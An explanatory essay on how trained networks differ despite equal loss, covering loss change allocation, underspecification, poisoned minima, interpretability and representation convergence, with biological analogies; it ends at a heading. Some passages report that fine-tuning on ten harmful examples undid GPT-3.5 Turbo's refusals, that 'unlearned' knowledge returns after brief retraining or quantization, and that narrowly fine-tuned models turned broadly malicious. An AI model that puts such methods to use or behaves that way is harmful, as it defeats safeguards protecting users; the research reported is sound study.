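Noise affects constrained weights too. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed Loss Change Allocation to measure how much each weight contributes to learning. At every step, the method multiplies the change in each weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, computed on the whole training set. A negative result means the change helped lower the loss. Because the derivatives change during the step, the method averages them over its start, middle and end, so that the contributions add up to the actual change in the loss.

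In the first training step of the two-weight chain, the loss fell by 2.62. The method assigns 2.07 of this to w₁ and 0.55 to w₂. Using only the derivatives at the start would give 2.56 and 0.64, which add up to 3.20, more than the actual fall. In real networks this error accumulates. Lan and colleagues found that using only the starting derivatives overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% in the best case and more than 4,000% in the worst.

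They applied the method to four small image classifiers, which they trained with SGD and with Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. The table gives the average share of weights whose movement helped at a given step, excluding weights with no effect.

| Network and images | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 54.0% | 51.8% |
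| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Most weights helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the rest, so these numbers don't mean that nearly half the weights are useless. In ResNet-20, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps, which is consistent with swinging from side to side across a valley in the loss. A step that follows the exact derivative for one batch can still move a weight the wrong way for the whole training set. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, adds to the swings.

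In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, changes to the first and last layers raised the training loss on balance, and freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved training. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer lagged slightly behind the others as they all swung back and forth. To test this, they gave it less momentum than the other layers, so that its steps relied on more recent derivatives. Changes to the last layer then lowered the loss on balance, although neighbouring layers lowered it less than before.

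About 20% of the weights in the fully connected network had no effect on the loss, mostly because they multiplied pixels near the edges that were blank in every image. The weights on these pixels are real counterparts of the second weight in the two-input network. Lan and colleagues trained without a weight penalty, so these weights would have kept their starting values.

### Abilities that training no longer uses

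An ability that a network learned early in training may stop affecting the loss when the data change. The weights that support it could then stay as they are, shrink through weight decay, or change as the network learns something else.

Samyak Jain and colleagues studied this in 2023 with small transformers and artificial tasks. In one task, a model learned to count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count a different letter. The model stopped giving the old answers, but a little more training brought them back much faster than a model without the ability could learn the task. In some cases, pruning a few weights was enough to restore the ability. They concluded that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place.

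Later work on larger models suggests the same thing. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples made it answer many requests that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods for making a model "unlearn" facts. They retrained the models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from those. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

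Rounding can have a similar effect. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after certain unlearning methods, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% once their weights were quantized to 4 bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

These experiments mostly involved short periods of further training, and the methods were often designed to preserve the model's other abilities. Longer training on different data can destroy an ability. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network trained on one task and then another may lose its ability to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the second task changes any weights that affect its loss, including those the first task needed. The gradient leaves an unused ability intact only if the weights behind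 it also have no effect on the loss on the new data.

Unused genes don't last as long, because mutations keep damaging them. Charles Marshall and colleagues estimated in 1994 that a silenced gene has a reasonable chance of still working after up to about 6 million years, but very little chance after 10 million. Blind cavefish have not yet lost all their working genes for sight. When Richard Borowsky crossed fish from different caves in 2008, some of their offspring could see, because each parent supplied working versions of genes that the other had lost.

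Without weight decay, a free weight has no such time limit. Even with decay, fine-tuning is usually too short to shrink a free weight much. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink it by only 0.1%. The shrinkage is much larger over a long pretraining run, and it compounds when a mechanism has several stages. If two weights that multiply each other both fall to 5% of their original values, their product falls to 0.25%, unless a normalisation layer between them restores the scale.

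## Do networks with equal training loss behave alike on new inputs?

A genetic difference can have no effect in one environment and a large effect in another. Biologists call such differences cryptic genetic variation. For example, carriers of the faulty butyrylcholinesterase gene are healthy until they receive succinylcholine. The best-known experiments on cryptic variation concern Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes.

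### Hidden variation in flies

*Organismal Roles of Hsp90* recounts that fruit flies with a faulty copy of the Hsp90 gene sometimes had deformed offspring, and that the affected body part depended on the flies' other genes. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist produced similar deformities with geldanamycin, a drug that inhibits Hsp90. When they bred affected flies together for several generations, the deformities became common and then appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90. The flies had evidently carried the relevant gene variants all along. Rutherford and Lindquist proposed that Hsp90 lets such variants accumulate without visible effect, and that stress exposes them by leaving too little Hsp90 for all the proteins that need it.

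Other biologists questioned where the variation came from. One objection was that a shortage of Hsp90 causes new mutations by freeing transposons, DNA sequences that copy themselves around the genome. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* replies that halving Hsp90 exposes hidden variation, but freeing transposons seems to take a much larger shortage. *HSP90 Molecular Chaperones, Metabolic Rewiring, and Epigenetics* describes another proposal, that changes in how cells package their DNA cause some of the deformities.

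In 2016, Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found that Hsp90 in yeast tended to hide the effects of genetic differences between natural strains but increase the effects of new mutations. This also casts doubt on biologists' earlier view, described in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, that Hsp90 suppressed the effects of genetic differences throughout the genome. Natural strains probably carry many hidden variants because selection has already removed the harmful ones that weren't hidden.

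Hidden variants need not be harmful when they show. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006) bred six closely related lines of flies in which the frequency of a deformed eye differed by a factor of up to 120 (*Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*). The lines did not differ measurably in several tests of survival, lifespan and competitive ability. In 2013 Nicolas Rohner and colleagues raised the river form of the Mexican tetra with an Hsp90 inhibitor and found that its eye size varied more than usual. Water as low in salts as cave water had a similar effect, so moving into caves may have exposed variation that selection could then act on. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, a 2025 study, also links the release of hidden variation to a beneficial reduction in eye size.

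A direction in weight space is therefore free only for a particular set of data, just as a mutation is neutral only in a particular range of environments. Suppose 100 copies of the two-input network start with random values of w₂ with a standard deviation of 1. The second input is always 0 in training, so plain gradient descent brings all 100 copies to the same training loss and outputs. If the second input later becomes 1, about a third of the copies will be wrong by more than 1.

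### Changing only the random seed

Researchers have run the same test on real networks by repeating the training with a different random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

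The models differed much more on sentences in which shared words are misleading. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The test has 1,000 such examples, so luck in the choice of examples would typically move a score by less than two percentage points.

Even the best models were only moderately better than guessing, which would score 50%. In five of the test's six main categories, the 100 models did about equally well. The training data had determined most of what the test measured, but not how much the models relied on shared words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes that grouping the models by whether low-loss paths connect them gives almost the same groups as sorting them by their scores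 on examples with misleading word overlap.

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in many kinds of network. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. This comparison is stricter in one respect than comparing networks with equal training loss, because the networks must also match on examples they have not seen.

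D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network that diagnoses lesions from photographs can improve its score by detecting the ink. Every network trained on those photographs should fail in a similar way when the ink is missing. If underspecification causes the failure, some networks should fail much more than others.

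For image classification, they trained 50 networks from scratch on ImageNet. They also took one network already trained on about 300 million other images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | 50 networks trained from scratch | 30 fine-tuned networks |
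|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some of the altered images, accuracy varied more than ten times as much as on ordinary ones, but the differences were only a few percentage points, far smaller than in the BERT experiment. Networks with similar average accuracy can still disagree about individual images. Two networks trained from scratch gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Some of this increase is expected because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

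The medical results are mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, and the networks' performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were fewer of those photographs, but that probably doesn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). For ten networks that diagnosed skin conditions, accuracy varied more than expected in only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With no real effect, four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time.

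In language models, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both affected behavior. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's score on the standard test hardly predicted it.

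Small differences between seeds can also come from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on all data from the same source. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences in error rate between the trained networks.

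Pretraining a large language model many times is too expensive for most researchers, so there is less evidence from newer models. In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues retrained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each. Most runs developed very similarly, with a few outliers. This suggests that pretraining usually gives consistent results on standard tests, but the BERT models also looked consistent until McCoy and colleagues chose a test on which their results differed.

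### Networks that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such a difference. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the image's category, and compared networks trained with and without the boxes. Networks trained with boxes relied on them heavily, while the others ignored them. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after the hidden units were reordered.

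Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks after allowing for such symmetries, the networks must rely on different cues. Networks that are joined by such a path can also rely on different cues. In the two-input network, for example, the training loss is zero all along the straight line between the solutions with w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 100.

They also tested whether fine-tuning on clean images would remove the reliance on boxes. In one experiment, they trained a network on images of which 60% contained a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate with a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to push the network away from its original solution.

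| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, random picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on clean images. But when the position of the box indicated a different class from the picture, the network from ordinary fine-tuning usually predicted the class indicated by the box. This would be expected if the weights that respond to boxes had little effect on the loss during fine-tuning, when none of the images contained a box. Higher learning rates could remove this reliance on the box. The boxes are artificial and unusually easy to detect, so the experiment shows that a network can still rely on a cue after fine-tuning, but not how often this happens in practice.

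### Poisoned networks

Seed experiments sample only the solutions that ordinary training reaches. To find out whether much worse solutions also fit the data, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks to do well on the training set and badly on other examples from the same source. They minimised

(1 − β) × (training loss) + β × (reverse loss on the other examples),

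where β sets the balance between the two parts, and the reverse loss is low when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

In a simple task with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, these "poisoned" networks classified the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary network and 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues started the poisoned search from many points along the path of ordinary training and found a bad solution near each of them. On photographs of house numbers, a poisoned network and an ordinary one both reached 100% accuracy in training, but on new photographs the poisoned network scored 28.2% and the ordinary one 97.1%. Guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%.

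Ordinary training avoids these solutions without being designed to. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because the poisoned networks lie in narrower regions of low loss, which have far less volume when there are many dimensions. With 10,000 weights, a region 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume. Huang's team also trained an image classifier with 13 different methods, including two that did not use gradients, and all the resulting networks generalised fairly well. This suggests that the shape of the loss matters more for generalisation than the choice of method.

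Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that poisoned solutions usually occupy less volume. They also measured the volume of networks trained on all the correctly labelled data, counting only a small part of that data towards the loss. These networks occupied less volume than networks trained on the small part alone, yet did far better on new images, which complicates the explanation based on volume.

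With little data, the largest regions contain poor solutions, and ordinary training finds them. Adding data shrinks almost every region, but it shrinks those with poor solutions faster. However, in the spiral task and in modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that training sometimes reached solutions that occupied less volume than the alternatives. They measured only the part of each region that a straight line from the solution can reach.

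Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope cite the poisoned networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they argue that the number of bad solutions does not show how likely training is to produce one. The experiment supports that point, but it gives little information about how likely training is to produce a network that handles all ordinary inputs well and misbehaves only after a rare cue. The poisoned networks fail much more broadly, on inputs just like those in the training set.

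### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a language model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code sometimes also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues built new data sets for studying the effect and noted that experts surveyed before its discovery became public had not expected it.

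Training on bad medical advice, for example, doesn't seem to determine how a model behaves on other subjects. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or bad answers about everything. In a later research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner and Soligo asked why training reaches the second, more general solution.

They first had to produce the narrow one. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work, so they penalized changes to the model's answers outside medicine.

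| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same, diluted with 12 times as much good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

They then compared the narrow and general solutions for three types of fine-tuning. Two used LoRA, with different numbers of adjustable weights, and the third added a single fixed vector to the activations of a middle layer. In every case, the general solution had a lower loss on the bad medical advice and needed a smaller overall change to the model. This remained true after they rescaled each change to the size that gave it the lowest loss. The narrow solution's loss also rose faster when they mixed random noise into the changes.

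The comparison of losses is less surprising than it looks, because training for the narrow solution also had to minimize the penalty. It is more informative that when Turner and Soligo removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions moved back to the general one. The gradient of the training loss led from one to the other, so the medical examples favored the general solution. Other narrow solutions with a loss as low as the general one's might still exist, since Turner and Soligo examined only those that their penalty produced.

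It is still unclear why giving bad advice about everything should improve predictions of bad medical advice. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose it gives the next token of bad advice a probability of 90% when it recognises the question, but only 1% in the 5% of cases where it doesn't. Its average loss is then 0.33. A general solution that always gives 80% has a lower loss, 0.22, even though its average probability is also lower. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researcher had not yet tested the suggestion.

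Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether other ways of training would reach a better-behaved solution. They fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The differences were small and shrank as they asked more questions. In these runs, unlike the BERT experiments, similar training loss went with similar behaviour elsewhere. But all the runs started from the same pretrained model, and changing the learning rate may not have moved them to different solutions.

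The pretrained model seems to determine much of the behavior that the narrow fine-tuning data leave unspecified. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question. This activity predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on seemingly minor features of the training data. For instance, a few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores can change substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that the usual tests do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

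### Does broader training data remove the freedom?

A few informative examples can constrain a direction that was free. Suppose the second input of the two-input network is 1 or −1 at random in one training example out of 1,000, and has nothing to do with the answer. The loss now includes 0.001 × w₂², so the best value of w₂ is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the full data set shrinks w₂ to 14% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to 0.005% after 50,000. But rare examples constrain the weight only weakly, since leaving w₂ at 1 would add just 0.001 to the loss, which might be too small to notice.

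In experiments on real networks, adding targeted training examples can greatly improve behavior on new inputs. In 2020 Junghyun Min and colleagues added sentences with their subject and object swapped to BERT's training data. Accuracy on examples that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%, while the standard test score stayed the same. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made this much less common.

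In both cases, the researchers already knew which behaviours the original data didn't distinguish. More data of the usual kind may not help, since a million more images without boxes would give no information about how to respond to a box. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that fitting the training data can't guarantee good results on different data, and that developers need more information about the task.

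Very large data sets cover many distinctions that nobody planned for, but they can still miss some. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers that had been pretrained on about 300 million images. These classifiers were much more accurate on every altered test than networks trained from scratch. Yet on images with altered contrast, their accuracy varied more than twice as much between seeds as that of the networks trained from scratch, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights.

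## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still reach it differently, as the two versions of the two-switch network do. Biologists have found that related animal species can also build the same organ with different genes.

### Different genes, same organ

John True and Eric Haag named this process developmental system drift in 2001. Related species keep a trait they inherited from a common ancestor, while the genes and developmental steps that produce it change. Similar traits that evolved separately, such as the wings of birds and insects, don't count, because nobody would expect the same genes to produce them.

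A well-studied case is the vulva of roundworms, the opening through which they lay eggs. *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* last shared an ancestor at least 250 million years ago, and both still form the vulva from the same set of cells. In *C. elegans*, a growth factor starts the process by acting through a protein called RAS. *P. pacificus* uses a different family of signals, called Wnt, which come partly from the rear of the body.

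*Different Paths, Same Structure* (Robinson, 2011) describes how Xiaoyue Wang and Ralf Sommer worked out the second pathway. The signalling protein EGL-20 attaches to two receptors. It triggers vulva formation through LIN-18, while LIN-17 inhibits it. Suppressing LIN-17 or producing extra EGL-20 therefore sets off vulva formation. *C. elegans* has none of this arrangement.

A lineage must keep forming a vulva while it switches pathways. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, describe two ways this can happen. If the ancestor had two mechanisms that were each sufficient, one descendant could lose the first and another the second, with no effect on fitness. Alternatively, selection may change another trait that depends on the same genes. This disturbs the conserved trait, and selection then favours further mutations that restore it. The second route works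 only if the conserved trait is not robust to mutation, because mutations that don't affect the trait can't repair it. Biologists often don't know which route a species took.

A network can eventually lose even a part that has long been essential. In *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026) simulated the evolution of the gene networks that control plant stem cells. Some links between genes became essential and lasted for thousands of generations, but populations could still lose them over longer periods as changes elsewhere in the network compensated.

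Crossing two species can expose such hidden differences. Cutter and Bundus (2020) explain in *Speciation and the developmental alarm clock* that genes that work well within each species may fail when a hybrid combines them. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compares these hybrids to the poor networks produced by averaging the weights of two good ones. But averaging can fail even when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units.

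### Dependencies that arise by chance

Biological machinery can also become more complicated without becoming better. In 1999, Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a mechanism for this called constructive neutral evolution, and Michael Gray and colleagues later developed a similar account.

*Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* describes how one protein can come to depend on another. Suppose protein A works on its own, and protein B attaches to it without affecting its function. If B's presence compensates for a mutation that would otherwise have ruined A, that mutation is neutral and can spread by drift. Once it has spread, A no longer works without B. The dependency could in principle disappear, but usually more mutations would deepen it than undo it. The organism now has a new essential part but is no fitter, as *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* points out.

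Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed a related case in 2012. Cells have a protein pump that contains a ring. In fungi, this ring consists of three kinds of protein, but its ancestor had only two. A gene duplication produced the third kind. Each copy then lost the ability to connect to some of its neighbours. The copies lost different connections, so the ring came to need both. The team recreated the ancestral proteins in the laboratory and found that one mutation per copy was enough to make the ring need both.

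Deleting either gene now breaks the pump, so a deletion test would suggest that selection had favoured the three-part design. Researchers can make the same mistake with a neural network. If two hidden units cancel each other out, removing one damages the output, but removing both has no effect.

It is uncertain how much biological complexity arose this way. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* extends the idea from molecules to behaviour, though it describes the behavioural evidence as limited.

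### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known example of trained networks using different algorithms for the same task comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found one method in a similar network. The network places the two numbers on a circle, adds their angles and finds the number at the resulting angle. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, or one full turn and 30°, which is the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

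The Pizza algorithm, their own discovery, averages the two points instead of adding the angles, giving a point inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 1 also lies at 15° but much nearer the edge, and that of 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

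The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. To ignore which side of the centre a point is on, the Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLUs can compute. But the Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. With 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but many are close to it. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

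This weakness also helps tell the algorithms apart. A Pizza network should be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle, while the distance shouldn't matter to a Clock network. On a scale where 0 means confidence depends entirely on this distance, a transformer with its attention fixed scored 0.17 and an ordinary one scored 0.85. Another test measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network starts by averaging the inputs. The similarity was 99% in the transformer with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

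Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention they left adjustable. As they left more of it adjustable, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed more adjustable attention before they changed. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues don't fully explain how the rest worked.

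### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined groups of hidden units together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed the flat disc expected of a Pizza. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention were almost the same as those with fixed attention. The remaining difference was statistically significant, though, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs still exist even if the hidden units are similar.

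McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both kinds of network as using versions of a more general method. Each group of hidden units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right answer. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar with approximate sets.

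The same description may be correct for both networks even if they use different algorithms. Merge sort and quicksort, two common ways to sort a list, both split the list and sort the parts, but programmers treat them as different algorithms because they split it differently.

### The same picture from different networks

Modular addition networks have few possible inputs, but it is still hard to see what all their hidden units do. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used networks that each draw a single picture. The input is the position of a pixel and the output is its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour at every pixel. Each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which lets researchers see how the network builds the final one.

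One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with SGD to draw the same skull. The evolved network's hidden units were much better organised. In the network trained with SGD, information about one feature was split among separate units and mixed with unrelated features. Changing single weights in the evolved network also tended to vary the picture in more meaningful ways.

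The two networks were produced in very different ways, since Picbreeder's visitors had no target picture and evolution could add new units and connections. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SGD itself causes the disorder, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it does. They hypothesise that large language models are similarly disorganised.

### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about how a single network works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn a general method for combining permutations, or reorderings of a list. Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) attributed a different method to networks trained on the same kind of task, and warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations.

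The two-switch network shows how this happens. In its first version, the first hidden unit adds the switches, the second adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is the first unit minus twice the second. Two explanations fit all four cases. In one, the first unit detects whether any switch is on, the second detects whether both are, and the output means "any but not both". In the other, the first unit already contains the answer, with 1 meaning yes and either 0 or 2 meaning no.

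Intervening on the first unit can distinguish the two explanations. When both switches are on, the first unit is 2 and the second is 1. If the first unit already contains the answer, changing it to 1 should change the answer to yes. The output instead becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which is still a no if only outputs above one half count as yes, so the second explanation is wrong. The first explanation passes every test in which a unit's value is copied from one case to another.

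Intervention tests can support several explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on this same task and systematically enumerated possible explanations. Several different parts of the network could do the whole task alone, and each part had several valid interpretations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both passed the intervention tests perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

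A network performs one definite series of calculations, but researchers can match more than one simplified description to it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control what the network does. It matters more if the explanation is meant to reveal the network's actual mechanism.

### Comparing representations

Researchers who think that networks converge usually compare the networks' representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden units. Few individual units match across networks. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of hidden units had close counterparts in the other models.

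Two networks can spread the same information across their units differently. Suppose two hidden units have the values (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Rotating these points by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every value has changed, but the points are still 1.41 apart, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Most similarity measures therefore give the same result after a rotation, and some also give the same result after any stretching.

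Almost any two networks will look similar under a measure that leaves out too many of their differences. If a researcher compares two networks with 200 hidden units each on 100 inputs, some combination of stretching and rotation can almost always turn one network's 100 activation vectors into the other's, even if both sets are random. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that claims of convergence have no clear meaning until researchers specify which differences they are ignoring. It adds that two networks may match on one set of inputs and differ on another.

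In one of Schiffman's experiments, three small transformers learned to predict sequences made up of four symbols, where the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one. In each model, the information needed for the task lay along 3 of the 64 possible directions. These directions were almost perpendicular from one model to another, but a measure that ignores stretching gave a similarity of about 0.99. Such a high score is almost inevitable for this task, because each model only has to distinguish four symbols, and stretching and shifting can turn almost any four points in three dimensions into any other four.

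Schiffman's results for six language models from four families are more informative. In each model, a single direction in the later layers controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activity along this direction reduced the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Across the same sentences, activity along these directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is expected, since Schiffman chose the directions for their effect on the same verbs, but it remained positive after he accounted for whether the nouns were singular or plural.

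Schiffman also compared how different models carry out one step of a longer computation. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect that John appears twice and output Mary. For each model, he fitted a linear rule that predicts how a change in activity at the repeated name affects activity at the end of the sentence. A model's own rule explained 77% of the effect on average, and a rule transferred from another model explained 60%. This is better evidence of a shared method than similar representations alone, though it covers only one narrow task.

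### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much broader claim that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

One study compared vision models with language models using about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, it found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. It then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches out of ten, but unrelated models would score about 0.01.

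*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more cautious, because larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. For example, there are 144 pairs of layers to compare between two 12-layer models, and 2,304 between two 48-layer models. If researchers report the best pair, the larger models have more chances of a high score.

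Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its representations no longer corresponded to the other's, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The same inputs were still close neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed.

The correction may itself be flawed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying it to the best score across layers can remove a trend in overall structure, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations rather than a shared reality.

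Even complete agreement between representations would not show that two models use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks both begin by placing the numbers on a circle, but their algorithms differ in the steps that follow.

### Which differences count?

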